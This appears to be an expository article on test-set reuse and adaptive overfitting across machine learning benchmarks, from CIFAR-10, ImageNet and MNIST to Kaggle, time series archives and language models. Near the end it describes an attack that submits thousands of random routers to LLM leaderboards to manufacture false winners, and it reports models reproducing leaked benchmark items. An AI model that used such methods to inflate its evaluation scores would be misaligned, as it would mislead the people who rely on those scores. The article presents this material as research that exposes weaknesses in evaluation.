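The 2018 study tested 30 models on the new CIFAR-10 images. The 2019 study added newer models to that comparison and tested more than 65 models on ImageNet-V2. Every model was less accurate on the new images than on the original test set, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet. The table shows two models from each benchmark.

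| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

ResNet-152 scored 78% on the original test set but 11 points lower on new photographs. It still outperformed AlexNet, and its lead grew slightly, from 21.8 points to 23.0.

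Across all the models, Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the old and new accuracies:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was one point better on the old CIFAR-10 images was about 1.7 points better on the new ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet, so both slopes are clearly above one.

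The order of models with similar scores was less stable. The top ten models in the 2018 study scored within a point of each other on the old images, but on the new ones, one fell four places and another rose three. Some reshuffling is unavoidable, since a score near 90% on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A small gain on the old images could also be larger on the new ones. Cutout, a training method that hides part of each image, added 0.12 points to one network's score on the old images and about 1.5 points on the new ones.

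### What a slope above one can rule out

If the gains of later, more heavily tuned models had been partly luck, they should have shrunk on new images. For example, if a quarter of every gain were luck and the new images were equally hard, the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy would be 0.75. In a severe case, new accuracy would stop rising while old accuracy kept climbing. The measured slopes were greater than one, meaning that gains were larger on the new images, so growing overfitting can't be the main cause of the drops in accuracy.

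A bias that inflated every model's score equally would not affect the slope. If reuse had added three points to every old score, the line would move down but keep its slope. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but it seems unlikely to explain much. AlexNet, from 2012, lost as much accuracy as networks that came after years of further tuning, so the bias would have to appear early in a benchmark's life and then stop growing.

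A harder test set can also push the slope above one, which could hide a small amount of overfitting. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this happens. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

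Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

If the new set has a higher μ and the same σ, every classifier drops by the same amount on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy). In percentage points, classifiers with accuracy near 100% lose the least.

The CIFAR-10 results closely match what a uniformly harder test set would produce. On the probit scale, accuracy falls by 0.42 to 0.47 for all seven models in the 2019 summary table, which range from an old method based on random features to the best network. A uniformly harder test set would produce the slope of 1.69 by itself, so the slope is not evidence that later models were better than their old scores suggested.

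An invented example shows how much overfitting this could hide. Suppose an older model scores 90% on the old test set and a newer one scores 95%. If both fall by 0.45 on the probit scale, they score 79.7% and 88.4% on the new set, so the 5-point gain becomes 8.7 points. Now suppose that one of the newer model's points on the old set was luck, and its population accuracy was 94%. It would then score 86.5% on the new set, and the gain would still be 6.8 points. The slope would be well above one even though a fifth of the original gain was false.

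The probit scale makes such a case easier to spot, because the newer model would appear to fall by 0.54 instead of 0.45. None of the seven CIFAR-10 models stands out like that, although with only 2,000 new images the margin of error for the best one is about 0.1. On ImageNet, the two oldest methods in the summary table fall by 0.31 and 0.32, and the six later ones by 0.34 to 0.36. Overfitting would produce a difference in this direction, but so would a wider spread of difficulty in the new images. The difference is also small. If the top model on the old images had fallen only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% on the new ones instead of 72.2%.

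### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

Recht and colleagues showed that the choice of images alone could account for the ImageNet drop. They built two other test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using images that more workers had selected. As far as they could tell, the images in all three sets were labelled correctly, but average accuracy varied by about 14 points across the sets.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
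|---|---|---|
| To match the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about as easy, but models scored lower on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the remaining difference to noise in the matching.

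They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. Their results so far match those of the rigged coins, but they will land heads on only about half of their next ten flips.

If seven out of ten workers selected a picture from Flickr, its true selection frequency is probably below 70%, because the raw Flickr pool contains many poor pictures and this one probably got some of those votes by chance. An ImageNet picture with the same seven votes had already passed the original curators' filter, so its true frequency is probably higher than the Flickr picture's. Matching the observed votes therefore produced a new test set with lower true frequencies than ImageNet's.

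Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. They assume the true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a lower average, in the Flickr pool. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has ImageNet's distribution, and the rest has the Flickr pool's. If α and β are both 2, 29% of the set is effectively unfiltered with ten workers per image, and 9% with 40.

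To measure the actual difference in selection frequency, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. This difference did not show in the original votes because Recht and colleagues had used those votes to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in the original data by repeating the matching with only five votes per image and holding back others. The five votes overstated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the held-back votes. After adjusting for the lower selection frequency of the new images, they estimate that only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remain unexplained.

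The correction leaves only 3.6 points that adaptive overfitting could explain, and other differences between the two sets may account for some of those. But it also lowers the ImageNet slope in their analysis from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Gains on the old images were therefore about the same size on comparable new ones, not larger. At the lower end of the margin, 0.92, 8% of a typical gain would not have carried over, or 1.6 points out of 20.

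Wrong labels may explain some of what remains. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the old validation set and found that about 12% of its labels were incorrect. They estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2 are also mislabelled. To get this figure, they counted how often two strong models agreed with each other but not with the label, and compared that rate with the rate on the relabelled images. The method assumes the models are equally reliable on both sets. If the new images are harder, some of the 436 could be mistakes the models share.

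### The lost MNIST digits

A random sample set aside when a benchmark was created would avoid most of these problems, and MNIST comes close to providing one. Its creators prepared 60,000 handwritten test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) returned to the US government handwriting collection behind MNIST and refined their image processing until their versions of the known digits matched the originals almost exactly. They used the same process to recover the missing 50,000.

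| Method | Error on the released 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, an early neural network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All of the error rates rose, but after 25 years of reuse the best model's rose by only 8 mistakes per 10,000 digits. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that ResNet-18 and VGG-11, whose error rates are too close to tell apart, swapped places.

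The increases might include some adaptive overfitting. Errors rose by 8% in relative terms for nearest neighbours, which has very little to tune, and by 22% to 43% for the other methods in the table. However, all the methods were tested on the same 10,000 released digits, so if those happened to be easy, every method would have scored better on them. The digits were also not a purely random sample, since about half came from only 48 census employees. Yadav and Bottou conclude that the decay of test sets "exists but is far less severe than feared".

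They attribute the stable order to comparing models on the same items. In their example, two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 digits and have 160 errors in common, which leaves 40 made only by the weaker classifier and 10 made only by the better one. The difference would remain statistically significant across as many as 4,545 comparisons planned in advance. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the weaker classifier's own error rate would be half a percentage point, wider than the 0.3-point gap between the two classifiers.

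### New questions for a reading test

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the exercise for SQuAD, a benchmark in which models answer questions about a passage. They took 48 unused articles from the original list of Wikipedia pages, in versions from around the benchmark's release in 2016, and had crowdworkers write 7,938 new questions under nearly the same instructions. They then tested more than 100 models from the public leaderboard. Scores are given as F1, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer, with a maximum of 100.

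The average difference between old and new scores was only 1.5 points, but the slope of new scores against old was 0.92, so newer models lost slightly more than older ones. XLNet, the leader, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while BiDAF, an older model, fell from 77.2 to 76.5. Mild overfitting could explain this pattern, but so could a lower maximum achievable score on the new set, which would affect the best models most. The human results suggest the second explanation. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.4, almost as much as XLNet's, although they had not tuned anything to the old questions.

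Three models scored higher on SQuAD's development set, a second set of questions with public answers, than expected from their test scores. The cause was contamination, meaning that their developers had trained them on those questions. The other models' scores on the two sets matched closely, even though developers had used the development set heavily to choose between models.

Changing the source of the text lowered scores far more than years of reuse did. Miller and colleagues built three more test sets in the same way, and average model scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by 3 points at most. On the Amazon reviews, XLNet dropped from first place to fifth.

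### Where overfitting appeared on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions allow a similar check without a newly collected test set. The organisers usually split the test items at random into a public part, which produces scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* used this design to study 120 competitions, 34 of which scored entries by accuracy. The most popular of these received 35,247 submissions.

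In most of the 34, the average gap between public and private accuracy was under two points and was about as likely to favour one side as the other. Five had larger gaps in the direction that overfitting would produce:

- In a contest on identifying floor surfaces from robot sensors, the public and private items did not come from the same source.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people.
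- One contest had only 90 public test items.
- Two others had only 209 and 100 private test items.

All five had either very little independent test data or a non-random split. The study doesn't count them as clear cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gaps shrank among the best entries, where overfitting should be worst. It suggests 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. Many UCR datasets have the same faults.

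A finer analysis did find signs of mild overfitting. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce a gap as large as the real one. In the four largest accuracy competitions, large gaps were usually more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission. We would expect this pattern if teams were adapting to the public scores, but the effect was small. Among the top entries to a contest on predicting insurance purchases, public scores were about one point too high.

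A recent contest on measuring muscles in ultrasound images shows that small gains can fail to carry over even when larger ones do. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) compares how 65 changes to one entry affected its public and private scores. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.81 but agreed in direction for only 69% of the changes. A set of late corrections, the best of about 20 that the entrant tried, improved the public score by 0.0092 but worsened the private score by 0.0003.

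Changes in rank can make such effects look more dramatic than they are. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a contest in which some of the top 100 teams fell sharply when the private scores came out, while others rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. When thousands of teams have nearly the same score, a tiny change in score can move a team many places.

### Newer models and corrected labels

These replications tested models from 2020 and earlier. No comparable rebuild of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet appears to exist for the models of 2025 and 2026, and some fields have never had such a replication. According to *HARENA* (2026), no known study has measured overfitting to the long-used datasets for recognising human activities from sensor data.

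Later work supports the finding that better ImageNet models tend to be better elsewhere. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports tests of more than 100,000 models on over 60 changes of data. Under most of these changes, accuracy on the original data remained closely related to accuracy on the new data. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) finds correlations of 0.76 and 0.87 between classifiers' ImageNet accuracy and their accuracy on two other image sets.

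ImageNet's old labels can still distort comparisons between different kinds of model. Volkov and colleagues used the relabelled validation set to compare EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On the same images, EVA-02 scored 91.3% with the old labels and 91.4% with the corrected ones, while GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, so EVA-02's lead shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7. Part of the change comes from more lenient scoring, since the new labels accept any of several objects in a picture. EVA-02 may also have learned the old labellers' habits from the training set, an advantage that new images with the same kind of labels would not remove.

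## How many points does choosing on the test set add?

Replication studies have to infer adaptive overfitting from new images, which may also be harder than the originals. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) avoided this problem with a controlled experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models, selected the best ones once by test score and once using separate data, and compared the two selections on the same test items. Choosing on the test set added about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 to 1.8 points on four benchmarks with smaller test sets.

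### Two ways of choosing from the same models

The choice was between values of hyperparameters, the settings people fix before training, such as how much a model changes at each training step. Choosing these on the test set breaks a textbook rule, but Fregonara and colleagues point to published code that does this for several well-known models. Official test labels are often secret, so researchers tune on a validation set and report their scores on the same set.

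Besides CIFAR-10, the experiment used MNIST-1D, a small artificial task based on handwritten digits, and three language tasks. These were RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). On each benchmark, the researchers tested eight network designs in 30 runs each. A run went like this:

1. Draw a training set at random from the pooled data, and split the leftover items into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
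2. Pick 30 random combinations of settings, and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

In symbols, the gap is

A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test)

where A(λ, D) is the accuracy on dataset D of the model with settings λ, and λ_test and λ_val are the settings chosen on the test and validation sets. The test set played no part in choosing λ_val, so the second term is an unbiased estimate of that model's population accuracy. The two sets are random halves of the same data, so neither rule picks better models on average. The mean gap therefore measures how much choosing on the test set inflates the score.

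The table shows the mean gap over the eight designs. For comparison, the last column gives the best-of-k formula's result for 30 equally good models with independent errors.

| Benchmark | Test items | Mean gap in points | Range across designs | Runs with no gap | Formula for 30 equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 48% | 0.5 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.9 | 20% | 1.8 |
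| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 | 13% | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.6 | 41% | 3.7 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3–2.8 | 26% | 4.2 |

When there was no gap, the two rules had nearly always picked the same settings. The advantage of choosing on the test set disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues re-scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models chosen on the test set averaged 86.12% on these images, and those chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16%.

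### Why the gaps are smaller than the formula

The measured gaps are between a quarter and a half of what the formula predicts. The formula assumes that all the models are equally good, but some settings are plainly better than others. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that, with the same noise, differences in ability can only reduce how far the top score is expected to exceed the best model's population accuracy. The formula also ignores that models tend to fail on the same items.

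An experiment by Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, lets us separate these effects. They scored eight configurations of one language model on the same 64 randomly drawn questions, and repeated the draw 20,000 times. With this much noise, eight equally accurate and independent models would give an excess of about 8.5 points. Shared mistakes cut that to 5.2 points, and real differences between the configurations cut it further to 3.1.

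### What the experiment leaves out

Fregonara and colleagues call the effect small partly because it is usually smaller than the variation between runs. The mean gap was below one standard deviation of the scores from repeated runs in 20 of the 24 cases on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of the 16 cases on the other two benchmarks. A gap that small would be hard to notice in a single run, but it still matters because averaging over more runs reduces the variation but not the bias. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about 0.25 points, so an average over 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.05, less than half the gap.

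The eight designs ranked the same under both rules on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbours with nearly equal scores swapped places. This is good evidence that rankings survive when everyone tunes on the test set, but they can change when only some people do. On MRPC, RoBERTa trailed the leader, DeBERTa, by 0.3 points when both used the validation set. If only RoBERTa had used the test set, it would have led by 0.9 points. Tuning only the second-placed model on the test set would have put it first on three of the five benchmarks.

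The experiment also covers only a single, simple search. Each run tried 30 settings chosen at random, without regard to earlier scores. Nobody redesigned a method after seeing where it failed or built on other groups' published results, as researchers in a field do for years. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They repeated the MNIST-1D test for one design with 100 settings, and 53% of runs still had no gap. However, they also enlarged the test set to 10,000 items, which would by itself reduce the gap.

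### From one dataset to a whole archive

No comparable experiment exists for the UCR archive, but we can estimate the effect. Suppose a method has 80% population accuracy on each of 112 datasets, each with 100 test items, and that chance errors are independent across datasets. The standard error of its average score is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 / (100 × 112))

or about 0.4 points, compared with 4 points on a single dataset. The best of 20 equal and independent methods would have an average about 0.7 points too high, compared with 7.5 points on one dataset.

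To allow for shared mistakes, write the chance error of method i, in standard errors, as

√ρ W + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ

a standard form that *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* (2018) also uses. Here W is luck that all the methods share, Zᵢ is luck specific to one method, and ρ is the correlation between any two methods' errors. Only Zᵢ affects which method wins, so correlation multiplies the winner's advantage over an average method by √(1 − ρ).

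Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models agree with each other 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This implies a correlation of 1 − 15/38, or about 0.6. If time series methods are similarly correlated, the 0.7 points fall to about 0.4.

The next table changes the assumptions one at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Expected excess in points |
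|---|---|
| 20 equal, independent methods; 100 test items per dataset | 0.7 |
| Errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Test sets vary in size like the 30 further datasets | 0.5 |
| Datasets come in threes with identical luck | 1.2 |
| 1,000 methods instead of 20 | 1.2 |
| Five rounds of choosing among 20 versions | 1.6 |
| 1,000 methods with errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.8 |

Small test sets contribute most of the noise in the average score. The 30 further datasets that Middlehurst and colleagues collected have 533 test items on average, but their average score is about as noisy as if each had 168. Because 168 is still more than the 100 assumed here, the excess falls to 0.5 points. It would be larger for an archive with many sets like *Coffee* and *Car*, which have 28 and 60 test items according to *An Improvement of PAA on Trend-Based Approximation for Time Series* (2019).

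The three pig datasets come from the same 52 animals, so a method that scores well by chance on one may do so on all three. If the whole archive consisted of groups of three related datasets, and chance affected every dataset in a group identically, the 112 datasets would count as only about 37 independent ones. That is an extreme assumption, since chance rarely affects related datasets identically.

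Many of the thousand or more papers that used the archive probably tried several versions of a method. But the excess grows slowly with the number of trials, and even 10,000 equal, independent methods would raise it only to about 1.5 points.

Tuning components in turn, so that each choice builds on earlier ones, can add more points than picking the best of many independent methods. In the earlier example, a researcher who tuned five components this way gained about 15 points on a single dataset after 100 evaluations. Across the whole archive, the same procedure would add about 1.6 points if each component affected a different fifth of the items. Picking the best of 100 independent methods would add only about 0.9.

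Some features of real comparisons lower the estimate. Leading methods average closer to 89% than 80%, which makes their scores less noisy. Most recent comparisons also average over 30 random splits of each dataset. These splits reuse the same series, but they also test methods on items from the original training set. If the training and test sets are the same size, this at most doubles the number of distinct test items, which would cut the excess by up to about 30%.

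Developers can also choose between versions using only part of the archive. *FERRETS* (2026) describes a new classifier whose developers chose its default settings on 37 UCR datasets, about a third of the 112 in its comparison. Under the simplest assumptions, choosing among 20 versions this way would inflate the full average by 0.4 points instead of 0.7, and would not inflate the average over the other 75 datasets.

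The bell curve behind these estimates works reasonably well for a whole archive but not for a tiny test set. In experiments by Viakhirev and colleagues, the true excess was typically 60% of the bell-curve prediction with 16 test items in total, and 96% with 1,024. *Beef* has only 30 test items, so the earlier estimate of 12 points is probably too high.

### A check against real scores

The scores of two leading methods give a rough check on the correlation of 0.6. Across the 30 further datasets, the gap between HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiRocket-Hydra had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the gap varies as much across the 112 datasets, its average has a standard error of about 0.34 points. Dividing by √2 gives about 0.24 points for each method's own contribution to that error, almost exactly what the correlation of 0.6 implies.

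The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The 3.6 points include real differences in which datasets suit which method, as well as luck with the test items, so they bear on the harder question of how well a method chosen on these 112 datasets would do on new ones. Either way, the best of 20 equally good methods would score about 0.45 points above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 0.8 points above it.

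### How large are the gaps between leading methods?

Many of the gaps are smaller than that. *CADENCE* (2026) compares published results on 109 datasets. MultiRocket-Hydra, two versions of MultiRocket and HIVE-COTE 1 take four consecutive places, with gaps of 0.18, 0.03 and 0.11 points. Even re-running a method can make a larger difference. *Revisiting WEASEL 2.0* (2026) reports an average of 86.5% on 114 datasets, compared with 86.3% in the original paper.

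The newest record has an equally narrow margin. *In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features* (Cüppers and Vreeken, 2026) introduced MASHT, which passes the features from MultiRocket and Hydra to TabPFN, a network trained in advance to classify rows of a table. MASHT averaged 89.2% on the 112 datasets and HIVE-COTE 2 averaged 89.1%. MASHT won on 58 datasets and lost on 49, and the difference was not significant. On 71 datasets from the Multiverse archive, MASHT was 1.0 points behind HIVE-COTE 2, which was also not a significant difference.

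Selection alone could easily produce a record like this. Suppose the current record belongs to the luckiest of 20 equally good methods, and another group tries 20 more of the same quality. By symmetry, the group has an even chance of setting a new record, typically by 0.1 or 0.2 points. A lead of 0.1 points is therefore no evidence that MASHT is the better method, although this doesn't show that its lead is luck.

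The next table shows how many equally good methods a field would have to try before we would expect the best to lead an average one by a given gap. The third column uses the estimate of 0.24 points for each method's own luck. The last column doubles that estimate, in case small test sets and related datasets matter more than assumed.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Equal methods needed | With twice as much luck |
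|---|---|---|---|
| MASHT over HIVE-COTE 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| H-InceptionTime over InceptionTime | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| HIVE-COTE 2 over MultiRocket-Hydra | 0.7 | several hundred | about 10 |
| MASHT over MultiRocket-Hydra | 0.8 | over a thousand | about 13 |
| HIVE-COTE 2 over HIVE-COTE 1 | 1.2 | about 2 million | about 100 |
| RocketPFN over Rocket | 1.8 | over a billion | about 7,000 |

*RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) kept Rocket's type of random filters but replaced its linear classifier with TabPFN. This raised average accuracy on 92 datasets from 88.2% to 90.0%, which tied with HIVE-COTE 2. A gain that large is hard to explain by selection. MASHT's 0.8-point lead over MultiRocket-Hydra comes from a similar substitution, and luck is a less likely explanation because two groups found that this kind of change helps. However, both groups used the UCR archive, and MASHT was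 0.2 points behind MultiRocket-Hydra on the Multiverse datasets.

The required numbers differ enormously between the last two columns because the best score rises so slowly with the number of trials. Whether selection could explain a gap of around one point therefore depends on details that nobody has measured. The scores of closely related methods, such as two versions of InceptionTime, are also more strongly correlated than the table assumes, so a small gap between them is somewhat better evidence of a real difference than it looks. Selection among equally accurate methods could not plausibly produce HIVE-COTE 2's 13.5-point lead over DTW.

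*Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) tried to check whether InceptionTime owed its results to tuning on the archive by re-running the network with its second-best settings. Its average rank barely changed. The result therefore doesn't depend on one exact choice of settings, but this is a weak test for selection, because the second-best settings were probably lucky too. Among 20 equally good versions, the runner-up is expected to have about three quarters of the winner's luck. If luck adds 0.24 points to each method's best version, the top two versions would differ by only about 0.1 points, too little for such a comparison to detect.

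## Do language models break the reassuring pattern?

The replications in computer vision mostly tested models with one score per benchmark. Few of those models had trained on the test items, and a high rank mainly helped their designers publish. Language model developers, by contrast, publish many scores for each model, train on much of the public web, which can include test items, and compete for business partly through leaderboards.

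The clearest distortion so far comes from contamination. Evidence of adaptive reuse is weaker. Researchers have proved that multiple scores make a benchmark easier to overfit, and have found companies choosing among private variants of a model, but nobody has measured how much either has inflated a real language model's score.

### Many ways to be the best

ImageNet models are ranked by a single accuracy score, so everyone agrees on which one leads. A language model may lead in mathematics but trail in coding, so the best choice depends on what the user needs. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied how much more test data a benchmark needs when the best model differs between users.

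Their result bears on the idea that benchmarks survive reuse because researchers respond only to clear new records, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm does. A single score out of 100 with a minimum step of two points allows at most 50 records. Several scores can allow many more, since a model that sets no overall record may still be the best for someone.

Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria. If we call them maths and code and convert the losses to accuracies, three models arrive in this order:

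| Model | Maths | Code | Equal weights | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

On a leaderboard with equal weights, the second model would set a record and the third would not. If users could choose their own weights, someone who only needs code would see the third model lead by 30 points. Developers learn more about the test items from each new lead.

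In the general problem, a benchmark has d criteria and a hidden test set with n items for each. After each of k submissions, a user picks weights that add up to 1, and the organiser reports the best weighted score so far. Every report must be within a fixed error of the population value, however developers and users react to earlier reports. The smallest n that makes this possible is of order

- log k, if d is fixed;
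- √k, if d is at least some constant times log k.

Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. In base 2, log k is only about 10 for 1,000 submissions and 20 for a million, so the number of criteria needn't be unrealistically large. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, though, so we can't use it to decide whether a particular benchmark has too many criteria. The √k rate is the same as for reporting every score with added noise, so with enough criteria, reporting only the best score has almost no advantage.

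In the proof, an adversary uses the leaderboard to get answers to arbitrary questions about the test items. The adversary starts with a list of score profiles, each of which beats all the earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting. To ask a question, the adversary submits the next profile, shifted by a small amount that depends on the answer, and requests the weighting under which that profile wins. The shift is small enough that the profile still wins, so the organiser has to report its score. The adversary then subtracts the known profile from the reported score to get the answer.

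The number of questions therefore depends on how long the list can be. If users may combine the criteria in any proportion, the list's maximum length grows exponentially with d. If they may compare models on only one criterion at a time, it grows in proportion to d. In that case, ten criteria and a 10-point margin would allow at most 101 profiles, and reaching the √k rate would take on the order of k criteria.

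Allouah and Duchi prove that the √k rate remains even when the organiser hides the scores and names only an approximately best model. Running the ordinary Ladder on whichever weighting a user requests also fails. Suppose one model gets all the maths right and all the code wrong, and the next does the reverse. If the current request is for maths alone, the Ladder discards the second model and then gives a wrong answer when someone asks about code. Allouah and Duchi's Frontier Ladder keeps a profile if it is clearly better under any allowed weighting, and adds noise to what it keeps. It comes close to the smallest possible n, but no method can stop n from growing exponentially with d before the √k rate applies.

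### An attack on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They adapted the coin-flip attack to start from models that already work well:

1. Choose two real models that make different mistakes.
2. Build thousands of routers, each of which flips a coin for every prompt to decide which of the two models answers it.
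3. Submit the routers and record what the leaderboard publishes about them.
4. Build a final router that sends each prompt to the model favoured by most of the successful routers.

Suppose both models score 70%, and on 40% of the items exactly one of them is right. A router that chooses between them at random averages 70%, while one that always picked the right model on those items would score 90%. The majority vote pushes the final router towards 90% on the reused items. On fresh items its choices are still random, so its expected score is 70%.

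The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a router's overall result only if it set a new record. With several criteria, the attacker saw a router's result on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, and the researchers ran 250 trials.

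| Benchmark | Score gap, several criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95% | 49% |

The score gap is the largest difference during a run between the published best score and the best score on held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile in points, so one trial in ten had a larger gap. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial.

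The gaps reflect more than overfitting, because each covers the whole run, including the stage when only real models were on the leaderboard, and even those models score somewhat differently on two random halves of a benchmark. Comparing the two kinds of feedback is more informative, because both attackers submitted the same routers in the same order.

Requiring a clear margin of improvement prevented fewer false winners when there were several criteria. On HELM Capabilities, Allouah and Duchi reported a result only if it beat every earlier submission by more than half a point under an allowed weighting. This cut the share of trials with a false winner from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with several criteria. Larger margins reduced false winners further, but they can hide real improvements.

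This is adaptive reuse under artificial conditions. Developers don't build language models by submitting 32,768 routers that choose at random, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains hold on fresh items. Even if caution about small improvements doesn't protect language model benchmarks, other factors, such as the similarity between models, still could. The SQuAD replication is encouraging, but it tested older models on a single task.

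### Test items in the training data

Language models train on so much text that it is hard to verify whether a benchmark is in it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for direct evidence in four public base models, which are trained to continue text. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep generating text after the answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test set, with answers.

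The researchers counted an item as leaked only if one passage of output contained the whole question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored capitalisation and spacing but did not accept paraphrases or equivalent answers. For programming problems, the output had to match the benchmark's own solution in full, so a different working program did not count. They also excluded any item that appeared in the prompt.

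Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One output contained four consecutive problems in test-set order, including the original's misspelling "examble". The model also reproduced 85% of the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA, 80% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, and 35% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval. The base models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced only 9% and 7% of HumanEval, and no complete items from OpenBookQA or GPQA.

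Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong but keeping it in the total. The last column of this table instead shows the average accuracy on only the items that had not leaked, calculated from the published percentages.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84.2 |
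| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 |

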